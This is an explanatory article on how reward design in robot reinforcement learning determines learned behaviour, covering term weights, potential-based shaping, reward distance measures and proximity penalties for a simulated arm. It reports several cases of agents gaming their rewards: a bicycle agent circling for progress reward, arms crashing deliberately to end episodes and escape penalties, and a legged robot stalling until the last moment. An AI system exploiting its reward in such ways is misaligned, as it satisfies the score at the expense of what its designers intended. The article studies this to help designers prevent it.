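# How reward design shapes the behaviour learned in multi-objective continuous control

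## What does a designer decide when writing a reward function for a robot?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Engineers use it to train robot arms, walking robots and self-driving cars, usually in simulation first because physical machines are slow, expensive and easy to break. The score comes from a reward function, a formula that a designer writes by hand in most robotics work. It nearly always combines several aims. A factory robot arm, for example, should reach its target quickly, hit nothing, keep some distance from obstacles and move smoothly. These aims conflict, and the formula determines how much of one the robot gives up for another.

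Time in this set-up runs in short steps. At each step the robot is in some state (say, the position and velocity of its gripper and the location of the target) and takes an action. In continuous control, actions are real-valued quantities such as torques, velocities or steering angles. The state then changes, and the reward function turns what happened into one number, the reward. A policy is the rule that maps what the robot observes to an action; today it is usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task, and the return is the sum of its rewards, in which later rewards usually count for less:

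G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

Training searches for a policy with a high average return. The algorithm runs the current policy, estimates which actions led to more return, adjusts the network towards those actions and repeats. Three algorithms are common in this work, and all of them use the reward function as the designer wrote it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) presented PPO, which clips the training objective so that an update can't improve it further by moving the policy far from the previous one. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) proposed SAC, which reuses old experience and maximises a combination of reward and the randomness of the actions. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) trains one network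 to pick a single action for each state and two more to estimate the return that will follow, and it uses the lower estimate.

### One reward, written out

Consider an arm that must move its tip to a target on the far side of some pillars. A plausible reward for each step is the sum of six terms:

| Reward term | Amount at each step | Shape | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal | minus the distance in metres | linear | 1 |
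| Success bonus | plus 1 on arrival within 3 cm, which ends the episode | indicator | 5 |
| Collision penalty | minus 1 if the tip is inside a pillar | indicator | 0.2 |
| Proximity penalty | minus ((8 − c) / 8)², where c is the clearance in cm, if c is below 8 | quadratic | 1.5 |
| Smoothness penalty | minus the squared change in the size of the action | quadratic | 0.03 |
| Step cost | minus 1, always | constant | 0.05 |

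Clearance is the distance from the tip to the surface of the nearest pillar. Inside a pillar it counts as zero, so the proximity penalty is at its full 1.5. When the tip is close to two pillars, their penalties add up. A term's weight is the number that multiplies it before the terms are added. Hao (2026) used these terms and values to train a simulated Franka Emika Panda arm in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, along with two terms omitted here, one rewarding progress towards the goal and one penalising rising over the pillars.

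The formula contains many separate decisions, and the most basic is the choice of terms. An aim that has no term has a weight of zero. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that is rewarded for progress but not for passenger comfort, and so receives no penalty for harsh acceleration. The arm's reward has similar gaps. The collision term covers only the tip, so a policy that swings the elbow through a pillar receives no collision penalty. The smoothness term measures only the size of the action, so a robot that reverses direction at full speed on every step receives no smoothness penalty for the reversals. Terms can also overlap. A step inside a pillar incurs both the collision penalty and the full proximity penalty, for a total of 1.7, which is more than the collision penalty listed in the table.

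The designer also chooses the shape of each term. The collision penalty is an indicator that switches on at a boundary, so it is the same for a graze as for a path through the middle of the pillar, and it is zero one millimetre outside. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (Weihing and Eivazi, 2026) uses a linear proximity penalty, which rises steadily once any link of the arm comes within a threshold distance of the obstacle. A quadratic penalty rises more slowly near the threshold. With a threshold of 8 cm, a robot 6 cm from the obstacle receives a quarter of the maximum penalty under the linear shape and a sixteenth under the quadratic one. *Whole-Body Control of a Mobile Manipulator using End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the penalty near an obstacle per distance driven, so its mobile robot receives no penalty for parking beside a wall, whereas the arm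 in the running example receives one for every step it stays near the obstacle.

The reward's shape also affects whether the robot learns anything. Weihing and Eivazi tried a reward with only a success bonus and a target of 1 cm. Training failed because random movement took about 2 million steps on average to touch the target and produce the first non-zero reward. A designer may therefore add a distance term only to guide the search, even if closeness has no value in itself.

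The designer sets thresholds for where a penalty begins and what counts as success. The robot counts as having arrived within 3 cm of the target in Hao's task, and within 1 or 2 cm in Weihing and Eivazi's benchmark. Episodes in that benchmark continue after arrival, so the robot has to hold its position. In the running example, the episode ends as soon as the robot enters the 3 cm zone, so a policy that passes through the target at speed earns the full bonus.

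The weights on the reward terms get most of the attention because they can greatly change what the robot learns. In *Monolithic vs. hybrid controller for multi-objective Sim-to-Real learning*, Dag, Angleraud and colleagues (2021) trained a Panda arm with a reward based on distance to the target, a bonus for reaching it and a fixed penalty for coming too near a moving obstacle. With the bonus at 4, a penalty of 1 gave 95.3% success and 9.2% collisions over 1,000 simulated trials. A penalty of 4 gave 87.4% success and 3.4% collisions. At 8, success fell to 23.1% and collisions rose slightly to 5.3%. A designer who doubled the penalty to make the arm safer would probably not expect such a large drop in success. Dag and colleagues kept the best of three training runs for their controllers, so the small differences may be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the drop from 87.4% to 23.1%.

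The designer must also decide whether a collision ends the episode, a choice that is easy to miss because it is not a term in the formula. If it does, the agent avoids all later penalties as well as losing all later rewards, so colliding can increase its return. Weihing and Eivazi ended episodes on collision, and when they added a large penalty on acceleration, the agent learned to collide at once to stop the penalties from accumulating. The same could happen in the running example. An arm that hovers 20 cm from its target for 100 steps loses 0.25 per step, or about 16 after discounting, while an arm that crashes immediately loses at most 1.7 plus a single step's penalties. Crashing therefore gives a much better return until the policy has learned to reach the target. Hao tried ending episodes on collision in preliminary runs, and the policy without a proximity penalty ended up colliding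 in every training episode. He therefore let the arm pass through the pillar and continue.

Knox and colleagues also count the discount factor and the length of a time step as part of the specification, and found that only one paper in ten described every part thoroughly. If the designer of the running example halved the time step, the penalties for a second of delay and a second of contact would both double, while the bonus would stay at 5.

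### The implied exchange rate

When a reward function adds its terms together, their relative sizes determine how much of one offsets a given amount of another. With a time penalty of 0.05 per step and a collision penalty of 0.2 per step, one step in contact lowers the reward as much as four steps of delay. The pillars are 6 cm wide and the arm moves up to 5 cm per step, so at full speed it is inside a pillar for at most two steps, for a total collision penalty of 0.4. On these two terms alone, going straight through gives a higher reward than any detour that takes more than eight extra steps.

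The collision and step penalties alone don't determine how the robot trades collisions against time, because discounting and the other reward terms also affect the trade-off. Each step of delay also incurs the distance term. At 15 cm from the target, this raises the total penalty for waiting one step to 0.20, the same as the collision penalty, so the ratio falls from 4:1 to 1:1. Discounting penalises delay further. A robot that arrives one step later receives 4.95 instead of 5, a loss equal to a second step penalty. The proximity penalty works in the other direction, raising the total penalty for a step in contact to 1.7, or 34 times the step penalty. It also penalises passing close to a pillar. A step at 4 cm incurs a penalty of 0.375, or 7.5 times the step penalty, so a wide detour can increase the total reward.

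Knox and colleagues turned this kind of arithmetic into a test for published driving rewards. They compared three outcomes: a completed trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. For a given reward function there is some probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have equal expected return:

G(parked) = p·G(completed) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

From p they worked out how many kilometres per collision the reward function treats as acceptable. Nine of the ten papers they studied closely allowed the calculation. In seven, the crash halfway scored higher than the parked car, presumably because the car had collected reward for progress before it hit something. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American of 16 or 17, and the strictest would have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of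 the nine concerned a racing video game, where this is no great fault.)

Designers may have kept the collision penalty small because a large one, applied early in training while the policy still drives badly, can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this problem and propose starting with a small weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. This requires the designer to know the true value, which the designers of the published rewards seem not to have worked out.

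### Several objectives, one number

It helps to separate the objectives from the formula that combines them. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a reward that is a vector, with one entry for each objective. A policy's value is then also a vector, with one expected return per objective. Scalarisation turns this vector into a single number, most often by a weighted sum.

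As an invented example, suppose the arm has only three possible paths. Path A goes through a pillar and takes 12 steps, two of them in contact. Path B goes around the pillar in 16 steps and touches nothing. Path C takes 18 steps and touches the pillar once. C is slower than B and has more contact, so no sensible designer would choose it. Neither A nor B is better on both objectives, because A is faster and B avoids contact. The value vectors of A and B therefore form the Pareto front, the set of achievable value vectors in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

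The weights pick between them. If only the step cost and the collision penalty count, A costs 12 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.00 and B costs 0.80, so B wins. Lower the collision penalty from 0.2 to 0.05 and A costs 0.70, so the best policy drives the arm through the pillar. Nothing about the task has changed. (Methods that output many policies postpone this choice until after training.)

Hayes and colleagues question whether an engineer should make that choice, because writing a single-number reward means guessing both what the people affected by the system prefer and what behaviour the numbers will produce. Predicting the behaviour is hard even for an expert, because outcomes do not scale in proportion to weights. For example, doubling the weight on a power station's output does not double the output. There may also be no settled preferences to guess. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in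 *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the owners of a system often do not know clearly what they want to optimise, and that further requirements emerge once an agent starts to optimise one of them.

### Training reward and task metric

A task metric is the measure people use to judge the result, and it need not match the reward. Knox and colleagues think the two should agree where possible, apart from reward terms that exist only to help learning. But in most robotics papers, researchers train on one quantity and report another. For example, Weihing and Eivazi train on distances and penalties, then report how often the arm reaches the target without a collision and how often it hits itself or the obstacle.

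Return is a poor substitute for such measures when comparing reward functions, because the same path scores differently under each. A path that spends four steps at 4 cm from a pillar loses 1.5 under the running example and nothing under a version without the proximity penalty. But the designer also chooses the task metric, and it can mislead. Contact does not end the episode in Hao's task, so the plain success rate stays near 100% even for policies that collide in 80% of episodes. Hao therefore counts an episode as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without touching a pillar. As a simpler safeguard, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend reporting the return from each reward term separately, so that the people affected by the trade-off can examine it.

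The arithmetic so far supports the view that a reward function settles trade-offs its designer may never have considered. Some trade-offs arise only when terms are combined, as happened with a legged robot in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022). The robot earned its main reward for being at a target location at the end of the episode. Throughout the episode, it also received penalties for joint torques, abrupt actions and similar behaviour, and these were larger while it walked. It learned to stand still until the last moment and then run. Each term was reasonable, but together they favoured waiting, which kept the penalties low without losing the main reward. The designers countered this by adding a small penalty for waiting far from the target.

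One robot is weak evidence for a general claim. The arithmetic of a reward function shows only which behaviour would score best, and a real training run may never find that behaviour. Some terms may also change how fast the robot learns without changing its best policy.

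## When does an added reward term change the best behaviour?

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the mistake with a row of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and a move in the right direction adds 3. A step forward then has a net reward of 2 and a step back has a reward of −1, so going back and forth gains 1 every two moves. With no discounting and no time limit, an agent that does this forever collects more reward than one that goes to the goal.

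The repair is to take away 3 for every move back. The extra rewards then cancel over any loop, and circling gains nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule and proved that it never changes which policies are optimal. (The notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result to Porteus in 1975.)

### Potential-based shaping

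The rule assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the repaired bicycle example, γ is 1 and the potentials along the row are 0, 3, 6 and 9, so a step forward adds 3 and a step back subtracts 3.

The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards along a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounting each one as the return does:

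[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each step subtracts the potential that the step before it added, so everything between the first state and the last cancels. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, γᵀ shrinks the last state's term to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of all policies stays the same. Klassen shows that the best return available after taking an action in state s falls by Φ(s) whichever action the robot takes, so the best action also stays the same.

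In tasks that end, the designer also has to set Φ to zero in every terminal state, because no later step subtracts the final potential, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Suppose a car's potential is the number of kilometres it has driven, without discounting. A car that crashes after 5 km has collected a reward of 5. If the crashed state has a potential of zero, the crash adds a reward of 0 − 5 and the total is zero, the same as for a parked car. If the designer leaves the potential at 5, the total stays at 5, so crashing earns more than staying parked. The car also loses its progress reward when it completes a trip, so the incentive to arrive has to come from another term.

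Many robot tasks also stop at a time limit, wherever the robot is. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) handles this by setting the potential to zero at the last step of every episode. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the more general requirement that any shaping term left at the end must not depend on the agent's actions.

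Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added term does not have this form, there is a task, with its own rules of motion and original reward, in which no policy that is optimal with the term is optimal without it. The potential form is therefore the only one that is safe in every task, though other terms may be harmless in a particular task. In the earlier example of paths through and around a pillar, the path around it is best for any collision penalty above 0.1 per step. Raising the penalty from 0.2 to 10 therefore does not change the best path, even though this is not potential-based shaping. Lowering it to 0.05 does change the best path. To predict whether such a change is harmless, the designer has to know something about the available paths, which the theorem does not require.

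### Why a proximity penalty is different

A penalty for each step near an obstacle depends on where the robot is, not on a change in potential, so later steps don't cancel it. For example, an arm has to pass a pillar, starting and finishing 9 cm from its surface. The near path takes four steps, three of them at a clearance of 4 cm. The wide path takes six steps and never comes within 8 cm. Each step has a penalty of 0.05, as in the running example, and each step at 4 cm has an additional proximity penalty of 0.375. The example omits discounting and the other reward terms.

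Counting only the step cost, the near path totals 0.20 and the wide path 0.30, so the near path is better by 0.10. The table shows what two versions of a proximity term add to the near path. In the right-hand column, the potential Φ is −0.375 at 4 cm and zero beyond 8 cm.

| Step on the near path | Clearance afterwards | Cost per step near the pillar | Potential difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 cm | −0.375 | −0.375 |
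| 2 | 4 cm | −0.375 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 cm | −0.375 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 cm | 0 | +0.375 |
| Total | | −1.125 | 0 |

With the per-step penalty, the near path loses 1.325 in total reward, and the wide path is now clearly better. With the potential difference, the arm loses 0.375 on entering the zone and regains it on leaving, so the near path still loses 0.20 in total and remains better. Rewriting a proximity penalty as a potential difference, the "safe" form, would therefore remove the incentive to keep clear of the zone.

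Discounting changes the individual amounts in the right-hand column but not their total. At γ = 0.99, the arm loses 0.37125 on entering, receives 0.00375 for each of the two steps it stays, and receives 0.375 on leaving. After discounting, these four amounts add up to exactly zero, so the small positive rewards for staying beside the pillar produce no net gain. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns that it is wrong to claim a loop generates no positive shaping rewards, because single steps around it can carry them.

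Hao chose the penalty per step for this reason. With only a collision penalty and a step penalty, the best path should run along the pillar's surface. He wanted a different best path, and he says his term changes the optimal policy by construction. Roboticists call a penalty zone like his an "artificial potential field", which is confusing because the potential there is the penalty itself, whereas in potential-based shaping the robot receives only the change in potential.

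The same check works for other terms. The distance term penalises the arm for every step it spends far from the target, so it can change the best path, for instance by favouring one that gets close early. Its potential-based counterpart would reward each reduction in distance and penalise each increase by the same amount. Hao's reward also contains a progress term that rewards reductions and ignores increases, a milder form of the mistake in the bicycle example. A term that fails the theorem's test can still be harmless if another term outweighs it. In this case, retreating 5 cm and advancing again would earn 0.05 times the progress term's weight, while the two steps would lose 0.10 in total, so the loop gains reward only if the weight is above 2.

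### What shaping is for, if it leaves the optimum alone

A potential can make the best policy much easier to find. Suppose the designer could set Φ(s) to the best return achievable from s. The shaped reward would then average zero for the best action in every state and less than zero for every worse action, so the agent would need to look only one step ahead. In practice the designer has to estimate this return. In one test, Ng and colleagues used a grid in which a move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction, and they estimated the remaining steps as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

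Many algorithms keep an estimate of the return that will follow each action in each state, called a Q-value. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential already added to its Q-values. This explains why the effect is on learning, and it also suggests a limit to the theorem, which concerns the optimum. A neural network trained for a limited time often stops short of the optimum, and different starting Q-values can lead it to stop in different places. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, notes that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions, one of which is that the learner stores its values in a table.

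According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid learning to run, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics add direct reward terms that can change the best behaviour. Potential-based terms are guaranteed not to change it, but reports that they speed up learning come mainly from grid worlds and other small systems, also according to the study.

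Researchers have tried to extend the guarantee to more kinds of term, with mixed success. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that in 2012 Devlin and Kudenko allowed the potential to change over time and kept the guarantee. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way to convert any reward term into a potential that depends on the state, the action and the time. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion can alter the optimal policy, and they proposed shrinking the added term to zero by the end of training. That is sensible for a term meant only to guide the search, but it would be wrong for a proximity penalty because the optimum at the end of training would again be the path along the pillar's surface.

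### Scaling the reward and adding a constant

Multiplying the whole reward, not just one term, by a positive number also preserves the optimal policies, because it scales every return by the same factor.

Replacing a reward term with its average over the possible outcomes of each action preserves the ranking of policies only while the robot's surroundings behave in the same way. Suppose a gripper slips on 10% of its attempts. A penalty of 1 for each slip and a penalty of 0.1 for each attempt have the same average, so they rank all policies identically. If the gripper wears and slips more often, the averages no longer match. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) builds on a proof that, for a fixed task without early endings, two rewards rank all policies identically only if they differ by some combination of this averaging, potential-based shaping and positive scaling. More changes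 are allowed if only the best policies must stay the same, as in the collision penalty example. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) derives the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves the best behaviour unchanged in a task that never ends, but can change it in a task that ends. In the first case, a constant c adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's return. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this is potential-based shaping with the same potential, c/(γ − 1), in every state. But a task that ends needs a potential of zero in its terminal states, which a constant potential violates. At γ = 0.99, the step cost of 0.05 in the running example would leave the optimum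 unchanged only if the final step cost 5 instead of 0.05, which would cancel the entire success bonus.

The practical trouble is that policies differ in how long their episodes last, so they collect the constant a different number of times. Knox gives the condition: a constant is safe if all possible trajectories from a state have the same length, which rules out ordinary tasks with goal or failure states. Suppose an arm can reach its target in 10 steps for a bonus of 5, hover until a time limit of 100 steps, or crash after 2 steps for a penalty of 1, which ends the episode. Without discounting, the returns are:

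| Constant per step | Reach the target | Hover | Crash | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −5 | −100 | −3 | crash |
| −0.05 | 4.5 | −5 | −1.1 | reach |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | −1 | reach |
| +0.1 | 6 | 10 | −0.8 | hover |

Adding a constant above about 0.056 to the reward at each step makes the arm linger, and adding one below −0.75 makes it end the episode as fast as it can. For an arm that has not yet learned to reach the target, crashing earns more total reward than hovering at any step penalty above about 0.01.

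In Knox's version of the same problem, the constant is harder to spot. A reward of 1 for each action towards a goal, and 0 otherwise, gives the agent no reason to finish, because it can keep collecting reward by stepping away and coming back. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step makes it 0 for an action towards the goal and −1 for any other. The agent then does best by heading straight for the goal, but only if the designer knew which actions lead there.

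### Comparing two rewards before training

These rules determine whether two reward functions are exactly equivalent, but a designer who changes a term usually wants to know how much the change matters, preferably before training. The numerical difference between the old and new rewards is a poor measure of this. Multiplying a reward by a hundred changes its values greatly but leaves the best policies the same. If a reward is very small, reversing its sign barely changes its values, yet it reverses the ranking of all policies.

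Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores the harmless differences. It begins by converting each reward R into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn independently at random. If R consists only of potential-based shaping, this formula gives zero for every transition. The method then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions and returns √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

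Gleave and colleagues proved an upper limit on regret, the return lost under one reward by following the policy that is best for the other. The limit is proportional to the EPIC distance, so it falls to zero as the distance does. At γ = 0.99, however, the distance is multiplied by at least 1,600 times a measure of the reward's overall size, so the limit guarantees almost nothing at a distance of 0.1.

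The experiments are more encouraging. In PointMass, an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. The EPIC distance between a sparse reward and its shaped version was less than 0.001. A distance based on the correlation between their episode returns was 0.56, because shaping shifts the return by −Φ(s₀), which varied with the starting position. Gleave and colleagues then trained policies in PointMaze, where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal, with nine seeds for each reward. They had learned four of the rewards from data: one from reward labels, one from preferences between trajectories, and two from demonstrations using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. The returns below are measured with the true reward, and the last column comes from a maze with the wall in a different place.

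| Reward used in training | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| From reward labels | 0.036 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| From preferences | 0.069 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| From demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| From demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

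For the learned rewards, a small distance went with a good policy and a large distance with a bad one. But the test covered only four rewards in one maze, and the gap between good and bad was wide enough that almost any sensible measure might have found it. Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward, Mirage, to make EPIC fail. It equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The sampled transitions came from random movement, which rarely reached that spot, so Mirage had a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than any learned reward did. Adding transitions from an expert that could get round the wall raised Mirage's distance to 0.397.

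This weakness matters for proximity penalties, which are zero everywhere except in a thin zone around an obstacle. If the sample contains few transitions in that zone, the EPIC distance between a reward with the penalty and one without it should be close to zero, even though their best paths differ. EPIC can also show a difference that has no effect on behaviour, because by design it ignores how the robot's surroundings work. In a grid example from Gleave and colleagues, two rewards are 0.27 apart but have the same optimal policy as long as the agent never slips.

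Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, objected that EPIC draws states independently. It therefore evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, where a reward learned from data can have any value. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws next states from a model of the environment's dynamics. They report that it predicted policy performance better than EPIC in simulated multi-agent navigation and with a simulated robot arm. This gain concerns learned rewards, whereas a formula written by hand at least has an intended value even for impossible transitions.

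Skalse and colleagues, who include Gleave, later criticised both measures. EPIC can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically, and its limit on regret depends on the size of the reward numbers, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies earn nearly the same. They proposed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) as a replacement. One version takes any fixed policy, such as random movement, and uses the expected return from each state under that policy as a potential to standardise the reward. It also averages over the possible next states, which removes differences like the one between the two gripper penalties. It then divides each reward by its size and measures the distance between the results. This distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically, and it gives both a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case regret.

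In 49,152 pairs of rewards for small random tasks with 32 states, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. For continuous control, Skalse and colleagues compared rewards for Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target, but trained no policies. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for an exactly equivalent shaped version, 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order is right, but the first distance should be zero. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to sampling noise, which can only increase the estimate. With that much noise, a designer could not tell an equivalent reward from one with a small real change. Their proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses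 a related practical problem, comparing rewards when the sample covers few of the possible transitions.

Even an accurate distance between reward functions would predict how much return is lost, not how much the movement changes. In the pillar example, a proximity weight of 0.16 instead of 1.5 would subtract 0.04 per step at 4 cm and raise the near path's total penalty to 0.32. The wide path would then be the best, with a total penalty of 0.30. Under the original reward, switching to it loses 0.10, or 2% of the success bonus, and the designer could not tell from such a small regret that the arm now takes a different route.

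## How does a penalty for closeness to obstacles change the learned path?

A proximity penalty can make a wider path worth its extra length, and a small model shows how much wider the path becomes. A point-sized robot has to cross 2 m of open floor with a round obstacle of radius 0.1 m exactly halfway, and every metre of path costs 1. The shortest path with a clearance of d runs straight towards the side of the obstacle, bends around it and runs straight to the goal. It is longer than the direct line by about (0.1 + d)² metres. (For a clearance of 0.15 m this gives 0.0625 m, and the exact figure is 0.0628 m.)

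Suppose the only obstacle penalty is a fixed amount for touching the obstacle. Following the surface reduces the rest of the reward by 0.01, so the best path goes straight through the obstacle if the penalty is below 0.01 and along the surface if it is above. Raising the penalty further, even from 1 to 1,000, adds no clearance.

Now add a quadratic proximity penalty with a threshold of 0.2 m and a weight w. The extra cost of passing at clearance d becomes

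(0.1 + d)² + w · 0.2 · (1 − d/0.2)²

The 0.2 that follows w is a length of path. The model assumes that the robot travels 0.2 m, the width of the obstacle, at its smallest clearance, and it ignores the penalty on the way in and out. The total is lowest where a little more clearance costs as much in path length as it saves in penalty:

2(0.1 + d) = 2w(1 − 5d), so d = (w − 0.1) / (1 + 5w)

The table also gives the result for a linear penalty, which has (1 − d/0.2) without the square.

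| Weight w | Best clearance, quadratic penalty | Best clearance, linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 6.7 cm | 2.5 cm |
| 0.5 | 11.4 cm | 15 cm |
| 1 | 15 cm | 20 cm |
| 10 | 19.4 cm | 20 cm |

The clearance never exceeds the threshold of 20 cm, because moving farther away no longer reduces the penalty. The threshold therefore sets the maximum clearance, and the weight determines how close the robot's path comes to that maximum. At a weight of 1, halving the threshold to 10 cm gives a clearance of 9 cm, close to the maximum, while doubling it to 40 cm gives only 17.8 cm. The linear penalty is harder to tune because it has no effect on the path up to a weight of 0.2 and produces the full 20 cm from 0.6 upwards, so all the intermediate clearances lie within that narrow range of weights.

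A collision penalty does produce some clearance if the robot is uncertain where the obstacle is. Suppose the distance to the obstacle has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20 mm. The expected penalty is then the collision penalty times the probability that the error is larger than the planned clearance. The best clearance is about 58 mm for a penalty of 1, 71 mm for a penalty of 10 and 83 mm for a penalty of 100. Each tenfold increase adds only 12 or 13 mm because the probability of contact falls steeply with distance. In the model without uncertainty, raising the weight of the quadratic proximity penalty from 0.1 to 1 added 150 mm.

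### A test with obstacles the robot cannot see

Hao compared the two kinds of penalty on his simulated arm. The policy observed the position and velocity of the arm's tip and the position of the target, but nothing about the two pillars. The pillars' positions varied randomly by only up to 15 mm between episodes, so the network could learn the layout from experience. It could not sense this drift or the pillars' radius, which was 30 mm in training and up to 55 mm in the tests. The direct line to every target crossed at least one pillar.

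Hao used PPO to train the arm on five versions of the reward, with 30 seeds per version, and tested every policy on 50 targets. Safe success still means reaching the target without touching a pillar. Clearance is the smallest distance between the tip and a pillar during an episode, averaged over the seeds.

| Reward | Clearance, 30 mm pillars | Safe success, 30 mm | Safe success, 40 mm | Safe success, 55 mm |
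|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| No progress term | 45.8 mm | 93.7% | 93.7% | 88.3% |
| No proximity penalty | 8.4 mm | 83.6% | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| No proximity or height penalty | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Distance, collision penalty and step cost only | 9.7 mm | 95.3% | 30.2% | 9.7% |

Hao mainly compares the full reward with a version that lacks the proximity and height penalties. At the training radius, the safe success rate was 94.3% with the penalties and 92.5% without them. The p-value was 0.44, meaning that if the two rewards were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 44% of the time. With the penalties, however, the arm stayed five times as far from the pillars, a difference that a designer who looked only at the success rate would miss.

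The third row is the cleaner ablation, because it removes only the proximity penalty. The gap at the training radius was 10.7 points (p = 0.021, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). But the arm never rose above the pillars in the tests, so the height penalty should hardly matter, and the third and fourth rows should be nearly the same. They differ by 9 points, which suggests that even an average over 30 seeds is imprecise. The differences at 55 mm are about 80 points, which is too large to be due to this kind of noise.

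The results for thicker pillars follow mostly from the clearance that the arm learned in training. The policy has no information about the pillars, so the arm takes the same path whatever their radius, and each millimetre added to the radius removes a millimetre of clearance. When the radius grows by 25 mm, an average clearance of 47.9 mm shrinks to 22.9 mm. A clearance of 9.6 mm disappears before the radius reaches 40 mm. The proximity penalty therefore gave the arm a fixed buffer but did not enable it to adapt to thicker pillars.

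### Could a larger collision penalty do the same?

The collision penalty in these runs was only 0.2 per step, which may have been too small. To test this, Hao retrained the arm without the proximity and height penalties and with the collision penalty multiplied by 25 or 50, using ten seeds for each setting.

| Collision penalty per step | Clearance | Safe success, 30 mm | Safe success, 40 mm | Safe success, 55 mm |
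|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |

The proximity penalty was at most 1.5 per step for one pillar, but it had a much larger effect than a collision penalty of 10. This fits the model with an uncertain obstacle. The drift was at most 15 mm, so once the arm's path allows for that, there are few collisions left for a larger collision penalty to prevent. The random actions that PPO takes during training add some further error. The higher collision penalty did lower the collision rate at the training radius from 6.5% to 1.0%. Hao notes that even larger penalties might widen the margin or outweigh the reward for reaching the target.

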